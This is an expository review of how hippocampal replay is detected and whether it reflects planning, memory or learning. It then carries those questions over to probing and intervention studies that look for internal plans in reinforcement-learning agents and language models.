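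Smoothness by itself would be poor evidence here because the 80-millisecond decoding windows advanced by only 5 milliseconds, so each shared most of its spikes with the next. The comparison with shuffled cells matters much more. In 27 of 37 sessions, the real data contained more replays without a ripple or burst than the shuffled data did. These replays also had decoded positions as clear as those in other replays, once the researchers matched the two groups for amount of firing.

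The missing fifth matters more than its size suggests because it differs systematically from the rest. Ripples tended to occur when the replayed path crossed particular parts of the arena, wherever the rat was. Requiring ripples in a study of this arena would therefore yield too many replays through those parts and too few elsewhere, and researchers could mistake this bias for the rat's preference for replaying certain places. Replays without ripples or bursts were also more common just before the rat set off for the well whose location it had to remember, which is when researchers looking for planning would most want to detect them.

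### A model in place of a line

A straight-line template mixes up two properties of a replay, how fast it moves and how orderly it is. According to Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, fast events tend to pass the usual tests even when they are less orderly. Their alternative describes how the replayed position z changes from moment to moment:

dz = λ dt + σ dW

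Over a short time dt, the position moves by λ dt plus a random step σ dW, where λ is the drift speed, dW is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. A large λ with a small σ gives a fast, smooth path. If only λ is zero, the position wanders at random, and if both are zero, it stays put. Within an event, the model can also switch between drifting, staying still and jumping anywhere on the track. Wu and Wei fit the model directly to the spikes, so uncertainty about the position carries through to the estimates of speed and noise.

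Wu and Wei applied the model to ripples from four rats on a straight track. About 45% of ripples during waking rest, and 15% of those during sleep after the run, contained at least 50 milliseconds of clear drift. The drift averaged 4.7 metres per second during rest and 4.0 during sleep, while the rats ran at about 0.5. To check that these replays weren't random wandering, they measured how far the position moved over different intervals. Doubling the time doubles the distance covered by steady drift but multiplies the typical distance of a random walk by only about 1.4. The selected events from waking rest were fairly close to steady drift, while those from sleep fell about midway between steady drift and a random walk. Events selected for drifting should show some drift, though Wu and Wei decoded them again with a model that had no drift. When they included all the ripples from sleep, the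 result was fairly close to a random walk.

The model's results still need to be compared with shuffled data. An earlier analysis, *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, reported that many replays move no faster than a real animal. Wu and Wei likewise found that the position stayed still for more than 50 milliseconds in 53% of waking ripples. But the figure was still 44% after shuffling the cells or their maps, and 56% after shuffling the time windows. By the first comparison, some of these ripples really do stay in one place, but by the second, there are slightly fewer of them than chance would produce.

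The choice of shuffle also affects a long dispute over *preplay*, sequences that supposedly match a track before the rat has seen it. Wu and Wei found more drifting in sleep before the run than in data with shuffled time windows, but not significantly more than in data with shuffled cells or maps. Takigawa and colleagues also found preplay at chance level with every method they tried. These results make it doubtful that the hippocampus rehearses particular tracks in advance, although its activity before the run may still have some structure in time.

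### Comparing two kinds of replay

Many studies test whether a rat replays one arm of a maze more than another. A shuffle test can show that replays of both arms exist, but one arm's replays may still be easier to detect than the other's.

Suppose the electrodes happen to record five cells with fields in arm A and three with fields in arm B. The decoder multiplies the evidence from different cells. If each active cell favours the correct position over a rival by 3 to 1, five cells favour it by 243 to 1 and three by only 27 to 1. Replays of arm A will get higher scores even if the rat replays both arms equally often.

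The rat's behaviour can have the same effect. If it visits arm A 50 times and arm B 10 times, the firing maps for B rest on much less data, and errors in them can put the fields in the wrong order. Maps also go out of date because some place fields move over time. A study that fits its maps early in a session may then report that replay fades, when the maps have become less accurate.

van der Meer and colleagues suggest comparing equal numbers of visits, which here means discarding 40 of the 50 visits to A. They also recommend testing the decoder on laps that it wasn't fitted to. The rat's real position is known on those laps, so if the decoder makes more errors in arm B while the rat is running, fewer detected replays of B are to be expected.

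Knowing the direction of a bias helps in judging whether it explains a result. A frequently visited arm should have better maps, which make its replays easier to detect. Yet van der Meer and colleagues cite two studies in which rats replayed the less visited arm more often. Uneven visits are unlikely to explain that result, though uneven numbers of recorded cells still might.

### Replay in people

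Researchers can rarely put electrodes in a healthy person's hippocampus, so they often use *magnetoencephalography* (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. MEG is fast enough to follow replay but can't pick out single cells. Participants first look at a set of pictures while researchers train a classifier to recognise the brain activity each picture evokes. They then learn an order for the pictures and rest in the scanner. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* (Liu, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) presented the usual method of analysis, which tests whether signs of one picture tend to follow signs of another at a fixed delay, such as 80 milliseconds, more often than chance predicts.

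Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, found no replay with this method during eight minutes of rest after learning. Their classifiers worked, picking the right one of ten pictures 42% of the time in the 21 participants they analysed. To find out what the method could have detected, they inserted artificial replays into recordings made before the participants had seen any pictures. Each replay consisted of the activity patterns for two pictures, 80 milliseconds apart.

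The method needed about 80 replays a minute to pass a lenient threshold and 130 to pass a strict one. Recordings from electrodes inside human brains suggest a rate of about 1.5 to 4 ripples a minute at rest, though nobody knows how closely the replay that MEG detects corresponds to ripples. Earlier simulations, which used artificial brain activity as well as artificial replays, had made the method look far more sensitive. When Kern and colleagues followed that approach, about 13 replays a minute were enough to pass the strict threshold. The artificial patterns were much easier to tell apart than real ones, and the artificial background lacked the brain's rhythms.

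Those rhythms may also produce false sequences. The human brain has a strong rhythm at about ten cycles per second. If the signals for two pictures both rise and fall with it, but one lags by a fifth of a cycle, the second picture will repeatedly seem to follow the first by 20 milliseconds. Kern and colleagues suspect that something like this affected their data even after the standard correction. Some participants with no inserted replays had higher sequence scores than others with 160 inserted per minute. This also makes it risky to compare people's scores with their memory performance. In the simulation, the team could not produce a reliable correlation between the two at any plausible rate of replay.

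Kern and colleagues' results imply that failing to find replay over several minutes of rest is only weak evidence that none occurred. They don't show that earlier reports of human replay were wrong, because the study tested one version of the analysis on a fairly small group, and replay may come in short bursts that reach the rate needed for detection. To support a positive result, researchers need a simulation with real background activity showing that the method could have detected replay at a believable rate.

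### The answers a decoder can give

In the worked example, the probabilities for the left and right ends always add up to 100%. If the rat were remembering another room, or if the two cells fired because of a smell, the decoder would still divide the 100% between left and right. Adding more cells makes the answer more confident, but the only possible answers are still left and right.

Every decoder in the rat studies above also depends on firing maps from a moving or exploring animal. The usual calculation assumes that if a cell fires 20 times a second at the left end while the rat runs, it fires at the same rate when the rat replays that position. Wu and Wei's model replaces the straight line but keeps this assumption. The human version needs a stronger assumption, that a classifier trained on seeing a picture can recognise the same picture when it comes to mind with the eyes closed.

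A decoder that can output only positions on the maze can even make activity look like planning. Suppose sweeps alternate between the left and right of a rat's head, as they did in the open box, but the rat is now approaching a fork. A sweep into the empty space on the left may be decoded as "left arm" and the next as "right arm". *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* simulates sweeps of this kind and compares them with sweeps that follow the track. The two should differ in how strongly cells fire near the fork, because sweeps that go straight out to the sides overshoot the maze there, but a list of decoded arms would not show this difference.

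Any decoder trained on labelled experience has this limit, including a probe trained to predict a network's next move. Researchers can expand the set of possible answers, as Takigawa and colleagues did by including a second track. They can also fit a model that finds recurring states in the activity without position labels. Such a model can find a sequence that no firing map would have predicted, but researchers then have to work out what its states represent.

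## Whether replay plans, teaches or remembers

Neuroscientists have argued for four explanations of why a rat resting near a fork would replay the left arm, assuming the decoding is right. The rat may be working out whether to go there. It may be correcting its stored value for turning left, so that it can choose quickly later. It may be refreshing a memory that would otherwise fade. Or the replay may be a by-product of how the hippocampus works and serve no purpose at that moment. Only the first explanation would make replay an example of planning at the time of the decision.

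### The case for planning

In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats in mazes with T-shaped junctions. As a rat made its decision, the position decoded from these recordings moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. This also happened at other important moments, such as when a rat was recovering from a mistake. These were sweeps during the theta rhythm, not replay during ripples, but it looks very much as if the rats were trying out their options one at a time.

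Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a much more regular version, in which activity in the hippocampus alternated between two upcoming maze paths about eight times a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point but did not appear to control directly which path they took. It could supply options for the rat to compare, though Vollan and colleagues found similar alternation in an open box.

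The best-known evidence from ripples comes from *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013). Four rats looked for chocolate milk in a 2 m × 2 m arena with 36 identical wells. Every second reward was in the same well, called Home, and the rats had to search the other wells for the rewards in between. Home moved to a new place the next day. During the first 19 trials of a day, no other well held a reward twice, so each trip Home was a new combination of start and goal for the rat.

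Over eight sessions, Pfeiffer and Foster found 2,028 sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. When a rat was away from Home, its sequences ended at Home more often than at any other well, and they followed the route it was about to take much more closely than the route it had taken. This was also true in the first 19 trials. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than Home, its sequences still matched its coming path and included Home less often. The rats showed no tendency to face the way they were about to go, so they weren't simply replaying whatever lay in front of them.

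A stored route can't easily explain these results. But the rat might have already decided to go Home, and that decision might have caused the replay. The arena also had no barriers, so a rat that knew where Home was could head straight for it. Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether such sequences could find the best way around an obstacle.

Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, looked for planning in 24 people. Each person learned two "worlds" with two paths each. A path was a fixed series of three pictures leading to between 0 and 9 points, and that number changed gradually over time. Each trial began with one of two pairs of shapes, and the person chose a shape to enter a path. Both pairs led to the same two paths. If someone won 9 points by choosing a diamond and then saw the other pair, having learned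 only to choose the diamond would not help. They had to know which shape in the other pair led to the same path.

Participants used past rewards equally well whether or not the shapes had changed. Before they chose, MEG recordings showed signs of the pictures on each path, in forward order and about 70 milliseconds apart. These signs were stronger when the shapes had changed, when knowing the paths was most useful. The increase was similar for the path the person chose and the one they rejected, and it did not occur for the paths in the other world.

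After the points appeared, the recordings showed replay of pictures from the *other* world in backward order, about 40 milliseconds apart. This replay was stronger if the person had rarely visited that world recently. Wimmer and colleagues interpret it as a way of preserving memories. After strong backward replay of a world, people's choices there also followed their estimated values more consistently.

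This is good evidence that replay can have different functions at different moments, but weaker evidence that people searched. They made only one choice per trial, so they could have learned which shapes were equivalent without going through the pictures. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that their task did not strictly require people to evaluate the steps of a path. Their method is also closely related to the one that Kern and colleagues found insensitive in recordings of people at rest. Comparing trials within the same people helps, because a false sequence that occurs equally in both kinds of trial cancels out.

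### The case for memory

In many mazes, the arm a rat is about to enter is also the arm where it has been getting rewards. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, designed a task that separates the two. Their maze had eight arms, and only one, the goal arm, gave a large reward. On each trial the rat collected a little food at a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose an arm. After the rat had earned 4 to 15 rewards from the goal arm, the reward moved to another arm without a signal, and the rat had to search again.

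The enforced pauses gave four well-trained rats plenty of time to plan. During the search, the arm a rat had just left, the arm it was about to enter and the previously rewarded arm were often all different. On those trials, the previously rewarded arm accounted for about 20% of all arm replays before the choice, compared with the 12.5% expected if each of the eight arms were equally likely. Two of the rats replayed the arm they were about to enter slightly more often than chance, and the other two did not. All four replayed the arm they had just left less often than chance.

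The old goal still dominated replay after the rats were reliably returning to the new one. Replay of the new goal increased only gradually, as the rats collected more rewards there.

If a rat needs to replay the goal arm to choose it, mistakes should tend to follow pauses without that replay. But three of the four rats replayed the goal arm about equally often before mistakes and before correct choices, and the fourth replayed it more before mistakes. Gillespie and colleagues also tried to predict mistakes from how often a rat had replayed the next arm, the previous arm, the current goal and the old goal, but their predictions were at or very close to chance. They also found no connection between replay and mistakes when they looked only at the last replay before the choice, or only at replays that ran outward from the centre.

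The rats did not avoid an old goal arm more often after replaying it. They should have if they were planning and replayed the old goal to remind themselves not to go there. Their visits to an old goal fell to the usual level within a few trials, but they kept replaying it at a high rate through at least two further changes of goal.

Gillespie and colleagues think that replay protects memories that matter or that might fade. Among maze arms that had not been the goal that day, rats replayed those they had not visited in the last five trials more often than those they had visited in the last one or two. The relationship was consistent across rats but weak. Even in the rat that showed it most strongly, time since the last visit accounted for less than 3% of the variation in replay.

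Carey and colleagues (2019) had already found that when rats short of either food or water chose between the two, their replay was biased away from the one they preferred. Gillespie and colleagues note that this replay did not predict the next choice from trial to trial. Wimmer and colleagues point out that animals seldom visit a place they don't value, so in rodent studies like this one it is hard to tell whether low value or lack of recent experience attracts the replay.

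Studies with electric shocks offer some support to both accounts. Gillespie and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats avoided a place where they had been shocked, and replayed that place just before doing so. In Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, four rats learned which of three arms was free of shocks. Some of their place cells changed where they fired as the rats learned, and these cells took part in replay more than the cells that stayed the same. Ormond and colleagues take this as support for the idea that replay stores new maps.

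The memory account can explain part of what Pfeiffer and Foster found. The rat had reliably found rewards at Home all day, so a bias toward such places would produce many sequences that end there. It doesn't so easily explain why the sequences pointed elsewhere when the rat was about to go elsewhere.

The two experiments also gave the rats different things to plan. In the open arena, each trip Home required a new route. In the eight-arm maze, the routes were familiar, so a rat that remembered the right arm needed no further planning and could have chosen it as soon as the last trial ended. Both results could therefore be right if replay helps rats find routes but not choose among familiar destinations. Gillespie and colleagues also allow that another brain region might use only the relevant replays, although they know of no evidence for this.

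### The case for learning

Replaying an unwanted option makes sense if replay is a form of training. Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that animals use quiet moments to improve their stored action values, so that they can choose well later without a search. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, describe the rule that decides which experience to replay first:

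priority = gain × need

*Need* measures how much the agent can expect to be in a given state in the future, with later visits counting for less. It is closely related to the successor representation, whose table M holds expected visits of this kind. *Gain* measures how much better the agent would choose in that state after the replay:

gain = Σ π_new(a) Q_new(a) − Σ π_old(a) Q_new(a)

The sums run over the available actions. Q_new(a) is the value of action a after the replay updates it, and π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the probabilities of choosing a before and after the update. If the update doesn't change these probabilities, the two sums are equal and the gain is zero.

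In the maze from earlier, suppose the agent has stored 4 for turning left and 3 for turning right. It then learns that the box worth 4 is empty, so the best box in room A is now worth 1. If it replays the left turn, the stored value of left falls from 4 to 1 and the agent switches to right. It then gets 3 instead of 1, so the gain is 2. If it replays the right turn, it confirms the 3, and the gain is 0. The rule therefore selects the left turn, and an experimenter would see the agent replay the left arm, which is now the worse option, and then make the better choice by going right.

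Need can outweigh gain. Suppose one place has a need of 0.5 and replaying it would improve the agent's choice there by 0.2. Another has a need of only 0.1, but replaying it would bring an improvement of 0.8. The priorities are:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The agent replays the first place, even though its choices at the second are much worse. If it came to expect twice as many visits to the second place, that place's priority would rise to 0.16 and the agent would replay it instead.

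The same rule can produce replay of both future and past paths. When an agent is about to set off, need is highest for the places just ahead and declines with distance. If all the updates would be about equally useful, the agent replays its coming route in order, starting with the next place. An unexpected reward at the end of a corridor changes the gains instead. At first, only the last step is worth replaying, because the earlier steps lead to places whose stored values haven't changed. Replaying the last step raises the value of the place before the reward, which makes the step into that place worth replaying. This repeats for each earlier step, so the agent replays its recent path backward.

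Forward and backward replay can both update a stored policy, so a path's direction alone does not show whether it is a plan or merely a recollection.

Antonov and colleagues used a version of this theory to explain a puzzling result from Eldar's group. People in that experiment moved among eight linked pictures for rewards. Those who made more use of the layout tended to replay moves that had turned out badly, and became less likely to repeat them. Antonov and colleagues simulated an agent that forgets, so that each stored value drifts toward the average reward. Bad moves gradually come to look better than they are, and because the agent seldom makes them, it has few chances to learn otherwise. Replay can correct this error. The simulated agent chooses by looking up its stored values, without searching.

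The human evidence for this is weak. In the 25 people whose recordings showed enough replay, the correlation between replaying a move and later changing it averaged only 0.04. Another problem with the theory is that an agent has to know what it would learn from a replay to calculate the gain. Antonov and colleagues, like Mattar and Daw, assume that the agent can do this using whatever model of the task it has. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, propose a rule that needs less computation. It selects experiences by how strong they are and how similar they are to one another, and temporarily suppresses those just replayed. Their rule also helps simulated animals learn, and it doesn't require calculating which replay would help most.

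*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) tested the learning account with a revaluation task. In a game, 24 people played a thief who chose between two rooms and then between two cash registers. They learned the whole layout, then visited only the second stage. In half of the blocks, the amounts in the registers changed, making the other room the better first choice. Finally, they made the first choice four more times without being told the results.

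fMRI scans taken while participants rested showed brain activity resembling that evoked by parts of the task. The stronger this activity was, the more participants changed their first choice. They may well have partly worked out their new choice before they saw the options again, instead of searching when they chose. fMRI is too slow to show whether the reactivated parts followed one another along a path. The result is also a correlation, and people who were paying more attention might both reactivate more of the task and choose better.

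Participants whose brains responded more strongly to unexpected rewards showed more replay afterwards. Momennejad and colleagues compare this to an algorithm called prioritized sweeping. When an agent gets an unexpected result in one state, the algorithm goes back to the states that lead there, since their values may now be wrong.

Replay may also prepare behaviour without changing any action values. Some neurons in and around the hippocampus respond when an object, a wall or a reward is at a certain distance and direction from the animal. In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) suggest that replay could attach this information to remote places, so that a rat arriving at one later could immediately recall that the reward is, for example, three steps north and head towards it.

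Bakermans and colleagues trained networks to choose a direction from this kind of information, and the networks found their way in new arrangements of walls and rewards without further training. Networks that received only their absolute position failed. In recordings from rats, new place fields appeared after replay events that involved newly discovered landmarks. When a landmark moved, new fields formed at the same distance and direction from its new position. The recordings don't show that replay caused these changes. If replay does store directions along a route, a rat could later take that route for the first time without any search.

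### Sequences that come from noise

Replay might also serve no purpose. Pfeiffer mentions that it could incidentally reflect groups of cells that were already connected, and artificial networks show how this could happen.

Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, studied recurrent networks that learn to keep track of their position from their movements. The networks have no goal and nothing to choose. Random noise constantly disturbs their activity, so they have to learn to correct for it. In an ideal network of this kind, the activity r changes over a short time Δt by

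Δr = D⁺s′Δt + σ²Δt ∇log p(r) + ση

The first term updates the position using the movement s′, which D⁺ translates into activity. In the second term, p(r) is how common the activity pattern r was during training, and ∇log p(r) points toward more common patterns, so this term pulls the network back toward them. The last term is noise of size σ.

Without a movement signal, the first term disappears. Noise continually moves the network away from its current state, while the correction pulls it toward states it has learned. The network therefore drifts through familiar positions in a plausible order, much as activity in a resting rat's hippocampus does.

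Two additions bring the drift closer to real replay. The first is adaptation, the tendency of real neurons to respond less after strong activity. Adaptation stopped the networks' activity from getting stuck in one area, but it also slowed the sequences down. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues then added momentum, which keeps activity moving in the direction it was already going. With both, the sequences travelled widely and quickly.

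In earlier work, networks with adaptation had also produced transitions they had never experienced. So an animal's replay of a route it has never taken is not enough to show that the animal worked the route out.

Noise alone less easily explains why replay is linked to what the animal does next. A network that drifts toward common states should favour the places where the animal has spent the most time. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, wells where rats had spent more time than at Home did not appear unusually often in the replayed sequences, and the sequences changed with the rat's next destination. Something besides time spent at each well must have influenced the sequences. It could be a plan, but a bias toward reward or a decision already made might also steer a noisy network.

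Two reviews suggest that replay may serve more than one function. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (Comrie, Frank and Kay, 2022) argues that the hippocampus generates possibilities, and that nothing obvious in a replayed path marks it as past or future. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the same generated sequences can serve as training data and as hypothetical futures for planning. This is plausible, but it means that researchers cannot tell how a replay is used from its content alone.

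### What interrupting replay can show

In 2012 Jadhav and colleagues used brief electrical stimulation to interrupt ripples in awake rats that were learning a W-shaped maze. From either outer arm, a rat had to return to the centre arm and then enter the outer arm it had not visited last. The stimulation impaired the rats' choice of outer arm but not their returns to the centre. Pfeiffer and Foster summarise this as a role for ripples in working memory, which holds information about the current trial, but not in reference memory, which holds rules that stay the same.

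This is strong evidence that something about ripples matters for such choices. But a rat leaving the centre arm has to remember where it just was, learn the rule of alternating, and pick the next arm. Interrupting every ripple could disrupt any of these, so worse choices could result from impaired memory, learning or planning.

The experiment also cannot show which missing replay, if any, made a rat turn the wrong way. During a single pause, a rat may replay the left arm, the right arm and the stretch it has just walked. Stimulating during every ripple interrupts all of these replays, along with anything else the hippocampus sends to other regions at those moments. Interrupting ripples only in the last seconds before a choice would make planning a better explanation than slow learning, but it would still not show that the rat had used a replay of the left arm to choose.

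Damage to the whole hippocampus is even less specific. Comrie and colleagues cite experiments in which such damage impaired rats' ability to make choices that depend on an internal model. But rodents can still navigate flexibly in some cases without a working hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports new routes to a goal that stayed in the same place. A new route therefore doesn't prove that an animal used replay to find it.

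A better experiment would decode each replay as it begins and interrupt only those that enter a chosen arm. This is hard because a replay may last only a tenth of a second, and it is difficult to tell from the first few spikes where it is going. Gridchyn and colleagues did something similar in 2020 with rats that had learned where to find food in two different enclosures. While the rats rested afterwards, the researchers interrupted ripples whose activity matched one enclosure but not ripples that matched the other. The rats later remembered the food locations less well, but only in the enclosure whose ripples had been interrupted. This shows that the content of replay can matter for memory, but it doesn't address planning, because the interruptions came long before the rats had to choose.

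### Four tests for an internal plan

The dispute suggests four tests that apply to any activity that looks like a plan, in a brain or in an artificial network.

**The replay's content should predict the choice better than past behaviour does.** Suppose a rat goes left on 90% of trials, and 90% of its replays show the left arm. Even if replay and choice are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of trials. High agreement may therefore show only that both follow the same habit. Investigators have to compare trials with the same recent history and reward, and test whether knowing the replay improves the prediction. Mistakes are especially useful because the animal departs from its usual behaviour on those trials.

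**A replay used for planning should occur before the animal decides.** A replay after the reward can't have guided the choice that earned it, though it may guide the next one. A replay before the animal moves may also come too late, if the animal made up its mind earlier. An experimenter can control for this by withholding a necessary fact, such as which arm of the maze is open, until partway through the pause. A plan that depends on this fact should appear only after the animal learns it and before the animal decides.

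**The activity should include options that the animal then rejects.** Otherwise it might represent only a choice already made, or looking ahead along a single path. Kay's rats and Wimmer's participants both represented more than one path. But a rejected option can also appear because it is old, rarely visited or poorly remembered, like the former goals in Gillespie's maze. If the animal is comparing options, they should appear more when they are strong alternatives, and less once the animal has learned that they are worthless.

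**If replay is planning, changing its content should change the choice.** If a rat is using replay to compare two arms of a maze, blocking replays of the better arm should make it choose the other more often. Blocking the same number of replays of an irrelevant place should have little effect. Jensen and colleagues could run this kind of test on their planning network because they had built its imagined routes themselves. In most networks, experimenters first have to find where the network represents the future.

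Even if altering a replay changes the animal's choice, it might do so through learning, by changing a stored value that the animal then looks up, rather than by misleading a search. Repeating the choice without the alteration helps to tell which happened. If the altered replay only misled a search, a new search should restore the old choice, whereas a changed stored value should keep affecting the animal until new experience or another replay corrects it. This is easier to check in an artificial network with frozen weights, where any lasting change must be in its memory.

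## Decoding the future from a network's activations

A replayed path can match an animal's next move even if the animal didn't use the replay to choose that move. Probes raise the same problem in artificial networks. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 6, a linear probe can predict the number it will write ten steps later by reading the 6 from the activations and adding 20 to get 26. The probe will be right every time, but its success doesn't show that the model had calculated 26 in advance.

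Researchers usually prefer linear probes because these simple classifiers can't do much computing of their own, but here a single addition was enough. More generally, what a network does next depends on its present situation, so activations that describe the present well will usually predict something about the future.

### Controls for a probe

A probe on a network's activations should do better than the same probe on the raw input. Suppose an agent always opens the best box in the small maze, and its input lists the values of the four boxes. A linear probe on that input can predict the agent's choice perfectly by using each box's value as its score and picking the highest, so perfect prediction from the activations would add no evidence. If the input shows only walls and corridors, a linear probe on it will probably fail, and success on the activations means more. An investigator should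 also try a more flexible predictor on the input, because a probe on the activations could outperform a weak one even if the network isn't searching.

An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, is another useful comparison. Its layers still combine the inputs in many ways, and some combinations may happen to make the answer easier to decode. If a probe does just as well on this copy, training didn't put the information there.

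*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang's warning that a flexible probe can score well by memorizing labels. In a *control task*, the researcher checks for this by swapping the real labels for random ones and training the same kind of probe. For example, if the recordings come from 20 mazes that the agent ran many times, each maze could get a random label, A or B. The network has no reason to compute these labels. If the probe still predicts them on new runs through the same mazes, it is recognizing each maze and recalling its label, and a probe trained on the agent's real choices may be doing the same.

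As with replay, the probe also has to predict the agent's future better than past behaviour does. An agent that has walked north for ten steps will probably be farther north soon, so a fair baseline should use the agent's current position and recent actions.

A probe that passes all these controls has found information that the network itself computed. The network may still not use that information, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

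### Predicting where a foraging agent will be

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used methods from neuroscience to look for planning in recurrent networks. Their agents live in ForageWorld, a simulated 96 × 96 arena, and see only the 9 × 11 squares around them. They have to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The cows in a feeding patch run out, so an agent has to leave and come back later. The main network has 512 recurrent units and was trained with a model-free method for three billion steps.

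In a new arena, the agents explored in widening loops and then began returning directly to patches they had found earlier. They preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. This looks a lot like planning, but an agent could also behave this way by ranking remembered patches with a learned formula, without predicting what would happen on the way to any of them.

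The team then fitted linear probes to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point. The probes beat a baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the future, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret as evidence of planning. But they also worked for positions about as far in the past. Activations that contain the agent's present position would produce both results, because an agent can't get far in a few dozen steps.

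The baseline, based on how far the agent moves on average, doesn't rule this out. Suppose that along one side of the arena, the agent's position has a standard deviation of 20 squares, and positions 100 steps apart have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who guesses that the agent will stay where it is has a typical error of

√(2 × 20² × (1 − 0.5)) = 20 squares

The best linear guess from the present position is halfway between that position and the agent's average position. Its typical error is

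√(20² × (1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 17.3 squares

So a probe given only the agent's current position can predict its future position better than the guess that it will stay put, even if the network has no plan. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that predictions of the past and the future relied on increasingly different units as the interval grew. A network that represents the agent's position and direction of travel would show this too, since the direction points toward where the agent is going and away from where it has been.

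The position signal also depended on an extra training objective, which required the network to output its own position relative to the start. When the team removed this objective, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Agents trained without it did worse in large arenas, so the signal seems to help, but they moved in much the same patterns as agents trained with it. The behaviour that looked like planning therefore didn't depend on the information the probes had decoded.

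The team did not report probes on the raw input or on an untrained network. The agents trained without the position objective partly make up for this, because their results show that recurrence and ordinary training were not enough. A more serious omission is a baseline that predicts from the agent's position and recent movements. A good test would use moments when agents leave the same place in the same direction for one of two remembered patches. It should be possible to decode the chosen patch from the activations before the agent turns, and changing those activations should send the agent to the other patch.

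### What the preceding text gives away

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, compared probes with predictors that had only the language model's raw input, the text so far. They had four open models, each with 24 to 32 billion parameters, write 500 long stories each. Another language model marked 23,355 events in the stories and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them, or more than one of these. At the end of each event, linear probes used the activations of the model that wrote the story to predict the types of later events. The text-only predictors used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to summarise a text.

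In every model, the probes predicted event types at least four events ahead better than guesses based on each type's overall frequency. But they beat both main text predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the apparent foresight may therefore come from the story so far. For example, if two characters have an unresolved quarrel, their relationship is likely to change at some point, whether or not its timing is already set inside the model. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a better text predictor might remove this next-event advantage too.

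They also pushed the activations of one model, OLMo, along the probe's direction for changes between characters. At one strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma, whose activations gave the best predictions overall, both directions lowered the share at higher strengths, and the text often broke down. The push continued throughout each story, so even the OLMo result doesn't show that the model had selected an event before starting to write it.

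Hanna and Ameisen tested a narrower prediction by training probes on activations from the end of a story prompt to predict which of four animals a model would introduce in the next sentence. On Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activations at that position in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original one usually stayed.

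The model could still use the story's opening sentence, so it could choose the animal later from the same clues that had helped the probe. The wording before the animal didn't seem to prepare for a particular one either, since "A small, curious" could introduce a fox, a squirrel or a kitten.

### Writing toward a chosen word

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" (recounted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the Plan?*, 2026). Lindsey's team had broken the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active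 at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed and suited the new ending. The researchers could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word, such as "green", by inserting a feature for it. These interventions give much stronger evidence than a probe could, but they cover only a few examples from a model whose internals outside researchers can't inspect.

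This result inspired the two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for a plan. They call it "forward planning" when a model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word, and "backward planning" when the representation shapes the earlier words to suit the later one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" before any capital.

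In their main test, a model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "a" or "an" before a noun such as "accountant". The team tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions. A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of them, so the "an" cases are the informative ones. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

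Inside the models, features for the coming noun activated other features that promoted the right article. When a model correctly predicted "an", switching off the noun features made "an" less likely. When it failed to predict "an", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The noun features had a much weaker effect when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so a feature such as "accountant" promotes "an" mainly through other features.

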